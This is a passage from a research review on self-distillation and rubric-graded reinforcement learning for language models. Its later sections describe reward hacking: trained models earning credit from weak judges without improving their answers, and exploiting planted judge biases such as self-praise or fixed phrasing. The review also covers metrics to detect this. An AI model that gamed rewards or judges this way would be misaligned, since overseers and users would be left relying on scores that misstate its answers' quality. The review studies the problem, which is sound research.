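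Adhinarta and colleagues also show that the teacher's token probabilities along one student answer are nearly the same with and without the solution. A single answer is weak evidence, though, and Qiu and Agarwal found that adding the solution widened the average gap between teacher and student in all 12 settings they measured. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They compared how a right solution and an irrelevant one shifted the teacher's predictions over 4,000 answers. Among tokens that both solutions shifted noticeably, more than 91% moved in the same direction. Words that express hesitation, such as "maybe", "wait" and "check", moved most often, and seeing a finished solution generally made them less likely, even when it was for a different problem.

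### Training the student to disagree

If reading a solution makes the teacher predict less exploration, a student that imitates the teacher should explore less and do worse. He et al. found this when they kept thinking mode off throughout and used an uncapped loss. Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

With a very low cap, the 8B model's answers instead grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. Over the same period, its predictions moved further from the teacher's, although the loss was supposed to bring them closer.

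The cap itself explains this. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives "wait" a probability of 0.30 and "so" 0.70, and the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.90. Using natural logarithms, the terms in the sum are:

- "so": 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.70) = 0.226
- "wait": 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.30) = −0.110

Without a cap, training moves the student toward the teacher, so "wait" becomes less likely. With a cap of 0.05, the term for "so" is over the cap and drops out of the update, because small changes in the student's probability for "so" no longer affect the capped value. Only the term for "wait" remains, and the student can lower it by making "wait" more likely. He and colleagues proved that the capped loss pulls the student toward a target that differs from the teacher's predictions. In this target, a token under the cap gets the teacher's probability plus a share of the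 probability that the teacher gave to capped tokens, divided according to the student's own probabilities. For "wait" this is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, so training pushes the student's probability up from 0.30 even though the teacher's is only 0.10.

How often this happens depends on the cap. He and colleagues set it to 0.0000001, so it applies to almost every token that the teacher prefers more than the student does. At 0.05, small disagreements stay under the cap and training handles them normally. Their result therefore shows only that the cap can push the student away from the teacher where the two disagree most, not that Zhao and colleagues' students were moving away from the teacher throughout.

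He and colleagues then made the reversal deliberate in Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA). Its target is proportional to p²/q, which favors tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. In the example, it would raise the probability of "wait" to 0.62. With a gentler target, proportional to p^1.1/q^0.1, the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 73.3%. The p²/q target worked for 30 or 40 steps, but then the answers grew longer until all of them hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens and accuracy fell to zero.

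The method hardly needs the right solution. With the stronger version, solutions to randomly chosen other problems led to peak scores of 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The right solutions had led to peaks of 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9%. These results don't show that wrong solutions are better, because He and colleagues compared peaks, used a single training seed, and tested on only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. But wrong solutions raised scores by 26 points or more over the starting models, and those gains are much too large for these limitations to explain.

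They also tested the best TRA checkpoints on seven sets of mathematics, science and logic questions. Average accuracy at the three sizes rose from 35.6%, 47.6% and 49.7% before training to 53.3%, 74.7% and 76.4% after it. They had tracked progress on AIME 2024, so the other six sets are a fairer check, and accuracy rose on all six.

These scores are less surprising given what the models could already do. On AIME 2024, TRA students scored 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8% with thinking off, while Qiu and Agarwal measured 47.8%, 73.3% and 75.0% for the untrained models with thinking on. The sampling settings differ somewhat, but pushing a student away from its teacher seems to recover roughly the performance a user could get by turning thinking on.

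However, longer answers alone are not enough. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, TRA lengthened answers from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens, but accuracy peaked at just 16.3%. This training taught the student to delay ending its answers, with much less effect on its use of words such as "wait" and "check".

A model teaching itself may have little to offer beyond what it already does, so He and colleagues also had a stronger 4B model teach the 1.7B model, using the ordinary uncapped loss. The student averaged 53.6% on the seven sets when its teacher saw only the problems and 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solutions.

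### Hints from the model's own successes

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains the student without a worked solution from outside. On coding problems, the student writes several programs and a computer runs them against test cases. The teacher then receives one of the student's successful programs and error messages from failed ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions.

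Hübotter and colleagues reported a 7.6% advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They trained on all the problems using half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated on the same problems using all the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the work, but trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over 200 steps.

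| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

New test cases are a weak check for memorization, because a correct program will usually pass them even if the model memorized it. SDPO taught the models to solve their training problems, but these models wrote fewer distinct programs per problem than models trained with GRPO, as one would expect if they were memorizing solutions. The half-point loss at 14B is within the variation between seeds, but none of the three models improved on new problems.

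The same thing happened across subjects. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions raised its chemistry accuracy to 77.7% with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. Its average accuracy in the four other subjects fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 points with GRPO. Training on biology, physics or materials science with SDPO also lowered accuracy elsewhere, but training on tool use, which involves choosing and filling in commands for other software, did not.

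To look for a cause, Adhinarta and colleagues estimated which small change to the model's parameters would most increase its reward on new problems. They then measured how closely each method's first update matched the direction of that change, on a scale from −1 to 1. For coding with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. In mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD on Qwen3 models had negative scores, yet many of those students ended up far more accurate with thinking off. The measure covers only the first small step, so it cannot predict the result of a whole run. The negative scores are consistent with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that thinking-off accuracy fell for 20 steps before it climbed.

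### Showing an outline instead

Defenders of the method can reply that a full solution is the wrong thing to show because it ties the useful ideas to one wording, order of steps and set of numbers, none of which the student can know from the problem alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, replaced the solution with an outline of the problem's structure. The outline lists what the problem gives, what counts as solving it and which constraints apply, followed by a series of steps. Each step names an operation, the conditions for using it, what it changes and the result. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the outlines from the solutions before training began.

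On the three tests from the original OPSD work, outlines beat full solutions by 2.0 points at 1.7B, 2.6 at 4B and 1.8 at 8B. The controls at 4B are the best evidence so far that content matters:

| What the teacher saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outline of the problem | 64.3% |
| Same outline without headings or step divisions | 63.6% |
| Outline with its steps scrambled | 62.2% |
| Outline of a similar problem | 61.8% |
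| Full solution | 61.7% |
| No training | 61.8% |

An outline for the wrong problem gave no gain, although wrong solutions did in the other experiments. Scrambling the outline's steps removed most of the gain, much as shuffling did in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. On new problems, students trained with outlines mentioned a reference solution or hint that was not in their prompt in 0.4% of answers, compared with 2.2% for students trained with full solutions.

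The accuracy figures need a large qualification, because each test's result comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on that test. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods using a single checkpoint per method for all three tests. In that comparison, the outline was 0.7 points behind the full solution at 1.7B, level at 4B and 0.7 points ahead at 8B. The lead in the main results may therefore be largely due to the choice of checkpoints, and so may the gaps of 2 or 3 points between the controls. A larger and newer model wrote the outlines, so they differ from the solutions in authorship as well as form.

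Another fix, Purified OPSD, keeps the full solution but discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution text alone. It also keeps the target close to what the original model would predict from the problem. In Qiu and Agarwal's test, ordinary OPSD had lowered accuracy on the five competitions by 1.9 to 3.6 points after 100 steps, while the purified version had raised it slightly, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The teacher's thinking mode cannot explain these gains, because both teacher and student had thinking on.

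### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure what a solution contributes, researchers need to train students that differ only in what their teachers read. The teacher's thinking mode, the student's thinking mode and the mode used in the tests each have to stay the same across versions, since these choices changed accuracy far more than any solution did. Testing the untrained model in both modes shows whether a gain is a new ability or one the model already had in its other mode.

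The wording around the solution matters too. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, the teacher with the solution also got instructions to explore different approaches and not be afraid to backtrack, while the other teacher got the student's plain prompt. Their 15.2-point gap therefore reflects the instructions as well as the solution. Adhinarta and colleagues kept the wording the same and still found a gap of 11.5 points at 8B, so the instructions are unlikely to account for all of Qiu and Agarwal's gap. Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the right solution with no solution, which measures the effect of all the added text, and with another problem's solution of similar length, which measures the effect of having the right solution. This three-way design is more informative than only removing the solution.

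The versions being compared must use the same loss, the same cap on that loss, and the same limit on answer length. Changing the cap can turn a pull toward the teacher into a push away from it, and much of the gain comes from longer answers. Researchers should fix the checkpoint in advance or choose it on separate problems, and they should report results throughout training, because the solution teacher's early lead had become a large deficit by step 100. They also need to test the student on problems it did not train on and run each version with several seeds.

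In the simplest arrangement, the teacher and student use the same thinking mode. If the teacher receives no solution or other extra text, the two copies make identical predictions, so the loss is zero and the student does not change. Any change in the student must therefore come from the text that only the teacher receives. Replacing the solution with one from another problem shows how much of that change depends on the mathematics.

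## Medical and science questions graded by rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, tests how much a model learns when a judge with a rubric sets the reward. They released a preprint in July 2025, revised it in October, and published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. They instructed the model that wrote the rubrics to produce 7 to 20 criteria per question. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

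One medical question asks which scan is most sensitive for finding a stone in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. The reference answer is a helical CT scan without contrast dye, and an essential criterion gives credit for naming it. The instructions to the rubric writer use the same question for their example criteria. One, labeled important, gives credit for explaining that this scan detects stones of different sizes and compositions. Another, labeled optional, gives credit for writing "The final answer is (B)", although the question in the dataset has no lettered options.

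Gunjal and colleagues tried both ways of applying a rubric. Explicit aggregation adds up the weights of separately judged criteria. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating takes less compute but is coarser, since some of the 16 answers must tie when there are only ten possible ratings. It still gave the best results overall, and they describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune.

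### The scores in each version

The medical model was tested on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation, and a language model grades responses against them. The science model was tested on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

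In the first preprint, the HealthBench score was about 25% when the judge gave a 1–10 rating with no guidance, 31.6% when it could compare each answer with the reference answer, and 31.9% when it had a rubric derived from that reference answer. So the rubric was much better than no guidance and practically equal to the reference answer. On the science questions, the differences were within the error bars.

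The ICLR version is more favorable, with Gunjal and colleagues reporting relative improvements over the plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A 31% relative gain on a HealthBench score of 25% would be just under 8 percentage points, and a 7% gain on a GPQA-Diamond accuracy of 35% would be about 2.5. In the October revision, they describe the rubric's lead over the reference answer as small but consistent.

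The error bars on the science test come from giving the same trained model the questions ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time. They don't measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated, which may well be more than 2 or 3 points.

### What the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues ran a second set of experiments that shows more clearly where the gains come from. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the models' scores when the judge gave a single rating with or without a rubric. In the rubric row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer.

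| Judge's guidance | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, the rubric alone 8.1, and both together 12.0. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer. The rubric beat the reference answer by 4.2 points here, compared with 0.3 in the first preprint. One likely reason is that the training and test conversations now came from the same benchmark.

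Rubrics help a surprising amount even when the model writing them has not seen a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested several models this way, and rubrics from GPT-4o led to the best score, 34.2%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model no larger than the one in training, still led to 31.9%. Most of the gain over a plain rating therefore required no expert knowledge. A checklist may make the judge read more carefully, or it may train the model to write the kind of answer that does well on a test graded by checklist.

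Some evidence supports the first explanation. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that physicians had approved and had a model make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning or adding outdated advice. Judge models of every size picked the original more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most. The test probably overstates the benefit of rubrics written from reference answers, because the approved answer in each pair seems to have been the reference answer. Rubrics written without the reference answer are a fairer comparison, and they helped less but still beat the plain rating.

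The rubrics have to be specific to the question. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with four generic criteria: that the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful. It did much worse than the models trained with question-specific rubrics. They attribute this to what generic criteria miss. The scoring may also have contributed, since four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five scores, and the many ties give GRPO less signal for training.

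The details of a rubric mattered less:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Without category labels | 38.8% |

Removing the pitfalls, which include most of the criteria about errors, did not hurt performance. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at guessing which mistakes other models will make. Removing the labels that told the judge which criteria were essential may have helped, but the gain of 1.6 points is small. The full rubric's own score differed by 1.3 points between this comparison (37.2%) and the previous one (35.9%), although o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers both times. In later work at Scale AI, *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept human weights for the evaluation but shifted the training reward toward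 criteria that the model could currently learn from.

### Who writes the rubrics

Physicians' time is expensive, and language models can write criteria instead. They wrote all of the roughly 305,000 criteria in the two datasets that Gunjal and colleagues released, more than six times as many as HealthBench contains. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced the need for experts by using health criteria general enough to reuse on new questions. They report that these criteria lower the cost without hurting performance, both for evaluation and as a training reward. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of the four generic criteria, unless criteria for health in general are specific enough. However, *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a test in which physicians' question-specific rubrics were better than coarser ones at telling good answers from bad.

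The largest of these collections is RubricHub, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, collected about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat, and had models write the rubrics in three stages:

1. A model writes criteria with a sample answer in view, following a list of principles. For example, each criterion should test one thing, and three graders should reach the same score.
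2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this independently, and a further step merges their criteria and removes duplicates.
3. A model compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles an unusual input efficiently.

The harder criteria from the last stage keep good answers from tying. With the full rubrics, even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1. The principles set a maximum of 25 criteria per rubric, but the finished medical rubrics average more than 30. Together they contain roughly 900,000 criteria, which no group of physicians is likely to have read in full.

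To test the pipeline, Li, Zhao and colleagues kept Gunjal and colleagues' questions and replaced only the rubrics. With the new rubrics, the trained model's score rose from 47.7% to 62.1% on HealthBench and from 76.7% to 82.5% on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. This is good evidence that the rubrics caused the improvement, though newer models wrote the replacements. In a separate test with RubricHub's own medical questions, training on rubrics that a single model wrote without the pipeline gave a score of 60.9%, and using all three stages raised it to 66.2%. So one strong model, given a simple request, could provide most of the quality.

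They left out penalties. Adding pitfalls to the training reward lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2% to 63.2%, which they attribute to judges being inaccurate on negative criteria. The score also depended on the choice of judge. Training with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge led to 60.3%, compared with 66.2% for the much larger gpt-oss-120B. A 30-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders nearly as well as the largest judges did, but the model trained with it scored only 62.3%, apparently because small judging errors add up over a training run.

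*QUBRIC* (2026) instructs a model to compare a stronger answer with a weaker one and turn the differences into criteria. Each criterion must contain every detail needed to apply it, so that the judge does not have to know the subject. Content that both answers share is also treated as critical, on the assumption that it is probably essential. This assumption is risky because two language models can easily share a mistake or a habit of padding.

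*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, derives its rubrics from a US government collection of scientific and technical reports. According to OpenTrain AI, the collection holds roughly 100,000 documents and the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judge grades with access to the source material, which the model in training never receives. Deriving the criteria from documents at least ties them to something outside the language model that wrote them.

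### Grading compared with imitation

The most direct alternative to a rubric is to train the model to imitate experts. Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on expert answers to the HealthBench training questions. The model scored 20.4%, compared with 23.9% for the plain rating and 35.9% for rubrics written from reference answers.

The experts' answers may still have been good teaching material. GPT-4o-mini set the reward in training and also marked the test, so the rubric-trained model could adapt to how it grades, but the imitating model could not. It would also help to know how the expert answers score, because if physicians write briefly and meet few of the criteria, a perfect imitation of them would get a low mark.

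Li, Zhao and colleagues made a second comparison. They had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each question and kept the one with the highest rubric score if that score was above 0.6. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 30,000 of these answers, trained a second with rubric rewards, and used both methods on a third.

| Training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 38.8% |
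| Imitating the selected answers | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Rubric rewards | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Imitation, then rubric rewards | 69.3% | 58.5% |

Rubric rewards outperformed imitation by 21.8 points on HealthBench and 12.6 on GPQA-Diamond. With the 4-billion-parameter model, imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 36.2% to 34.7%, while rubric rewards raised it to 47.2%. Results on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond matter more here, because a model can't pick the right option by mentioning more points. The comparison is uneven, though, because the imitation set covered all five subjects, while each reward run concentrated on one and probably had several times as many questions on that subject.

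### A test that resembles the training

One objection to most of these results is that HealthBench scores answers the same way as the training reward does, with a language model applying a list of criteria for each question. A model might learn to cover more points, add warnings and spell out each item, which would raise both scores without improving its medical advice. Gunjal and colleagues even used the same judge for training and evaluation.

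The researchers respond by citing results on GPQA-Diamond, which has no rubric. But the model they tested on it had been trained on science questions chosen to match the test's subject categories. The result supports the claim that rubric rewards can improve a model's performance on science questions, though the gain was small and, in the first preprint, indistinguishable from noise. It does not settle the medical result, because the medical model was tested only on HealthBench, which is graded by rubric.

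RubricHub's results cover more tests. The table compares the official Qwen3-14B, run with thinking mode off, to the versions that Li, Zhao and colleagues trained from the same base model.

| Test | Marking | Official version | RubricHub training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Rubrics | 46.7% | 69.3% | 22.6 |
| ResearchQA | Rubrics | 65.9% | 86.2% | 20.3 |
| IFBench | Program | 28.2% | 51.4% | 23.2 |
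| IFEval | Program | 85.6% | 92.6% | 7.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | 51.1% | 58.5% | 7.4 |

The gains on the two rubric-marked tests are about three times the gain on the multiple-choice test. IFBench is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. A program checks whether its answers follow instructions about things like format, but programs also checked criteria of that kind during RubricHub's training, and some of the training questions came from the researchers who made IFBench. ResearchQA supplied training questions too. On the whole, the models improved most on tests that resembled their training, apart from IFEval, where the official version had little room to improve. The models still improved on GPQA-Diamond, and the gain is larger than the one Gunjal and colleagues found.

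Li, Zhao and colleagues also report that their 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, by 69.3% to 67.2%. Their science version scored 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7%. These results give reason to question what the HealthBench score is measuring, though a small model may really be better at health conversations after so much practice.

Length is part of the problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Li, Zhao and colleagues penalized answers that came close to the 8,192-token limit, so an answer could still run to several pages without a penalty. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page ranks models by a length-adjusted score where one is available, to reduce the advantage of wordy answers.

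An average can also hide the failures that matter most to patients. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower than average, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A model could raise its average by being more thorough about minor complaints without fixing these failures. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a Scale AI team that included Gunjal, later found such false progress using a panel of three stronger judges (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

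### Which laboratories train on rubrics

Several companies have published models trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, describes Rubicon, a model trained with thousands of rubrics to improve at creative and other open-ended writing without losing its ability to reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues also classify Baichuan-M2, a Chinese medical model with 32 billion parameters, as rubric-based. In their comparison, it scored 58.8% on HealthBench and Rubicon scored 50.4%.

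*DR Tulu* (2025) applies the method to a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. Its judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. The model has only 8 billion parameters but scored 74.3% on ResearchQA, close to GPT-5's 77.6%.

It is harder to tell how much the developers of the largest models rely on rubric rewards. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite the technical reports on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two large Chinese models, but they do so when discussing evaluation, and a developer can grade a model with rubrics without training it on the grades.

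Rubrics are also useful when a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used program checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results from the mixture than from either alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that deduct marks for spurious steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

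## How models learned to satisfy the rubric without answering better

Rubric-trained models that score higher on HealthBench may not give better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked such models with graders that weren't used in training and found two problems. The training judge can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. The rubric can also be incomplete, so answers can meet more of its criteria while getting worse in ways it doesn't cover.

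### An earlier result about reward models

Researchers saw this problem before they used rubrics as rewards. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as training raises that score. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to raise a proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

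They fitted the gold score with a formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. If β is 0.4, it comes at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.79. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, while β was lower for larger proxies. A better proxy therefore gave a later and higher peak, but the gold score still declined afterward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

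### When the judge is wrong

People can read a rubric, unlike a reward model, but a language model still has to apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science questions. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and once with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120B, and kept the rest of the training setup the same. Three outside judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers with the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap in scores comes from the judges.

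On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the outside judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for 10.3% of medical criteria. Training makes answers that receive undeserved credit more common, so this error rate is a bigger problem in training than in an exam, where it might be tolerable.

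To measure this, the researchers tested each model on 300 questions every 25 training steps. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three outside judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose a model gets credit for four criteria weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three outside judges reject the one weighted 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one judge accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative.

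| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

They repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge, using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

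The rate can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge. It is a share of new credits, so it also goes up when real improvements run out and the judge's random mistakes make up more of what is left. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

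In medicine, training with the weak judge raised the outside judges' score from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, but the score slipped to 36.0% by step 450. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended. The HealthBench score, which came from a different grading model, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then falling to 27.7%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. By the rubric's standard, even training with the weak judge improved the answers for a while, but that judge's score did not reflect the end of the improvement.

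Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. Nearly all fall into three groups of similar size. In an invented example, someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain.

| Judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises against ibuprofen and suggests acetaminophen instead | Advice against ibuprofen, with no alternative |
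| Credits unstated content | 34.6% | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Taking these together can be dangerous" |
| Mistakes the topic for the claim | 29.4% | States that black stools can be a sign of bleeding | General advice to watch for stomach problems |

A vague, cautious answer could earn all three marks. The judge was instructed to count a criterion with several parts only if the answer met every part, but it gave credit anyway. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions.

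In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on whether an answer contains the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the general statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was present.

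The 82.0% covers only answers that had already won credit, some of which may have lacked the content to begin with, so it is not the judge's overall error rate. In one of the paper's cases, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether this depends on the region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for asking.

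Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges. Both times the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell.

Leading models make such mistakes too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4, one of the outside judges above, had to check whether a programmer had merged similar software tests into tests with variable inputs. It found some tests in this form, missed the repetitive ones that weren't, and gave credit.

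### Planting a bias in the judge

It is hard to tell which of a real judge's preferences a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known preferences to the scoring. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. An ordinary rubric judge gives a "clean" score, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature unrelated to the task. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding one feature at a time, on health conversations from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

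In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two (blessings in instruction following and the three-part structure in health), the model never adopted the feature, probably because it rarely wrote that way before training. The last column of the table shows HealthBench scores for the health runs and IFBench scores for the others. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench.

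| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

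The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones had it, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. In both datasets, the model exploited features with a higher ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, the part of the reward that tracks real quality also reinforces it. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Three features per dataset is limited evidence for a general rule. If the rule holds for real judges, models will first exploit the preferences most closely associated with quality, and a liking for long, thorough-sounding answers is an obvious candidate.

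After that, how quickly a feature spread depended partly on how hard it was to write. The three-part structure spread slowest. When told to use it, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The experiment used one small model, and a flat bonus for one feature is cruder than the mixed preferences of a real judge. The clean judge must also have had biases of its own. But because the planted bonus was the only difference between the runs, the experiment could isolate its effect, which observing ordinary training can't do. A preference unrelated to quality is enough to undo the benefit of training, and in four of the six cases the model ended up worse than it was beforehand.

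### Warning signs that need no outside judge

Checking each stage of training with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the model's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once with only the question. The gap is the average difference:

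Δ = average of (log-probability with question only − log-probability with rubric)

An answer that the model writes while seeing the rubric is normally more likely with the rubric than without it, so Δ is normally negative. If the answer's log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, Δ is −0.3. If Δ later rises to −0.1, the model has come to write much the same way without the rubric as with it. The negative of Δ estimates the same kind of divergence that self-distillation minimizes, with the rubric in place of the worked solution.

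The comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, and they did. In medicine with the weak judge, the outside judges scored these answers between 75% and 83% throughout training. Even the untrained model scored 75% when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score the trained model reached without it. These scores are less impressive because many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

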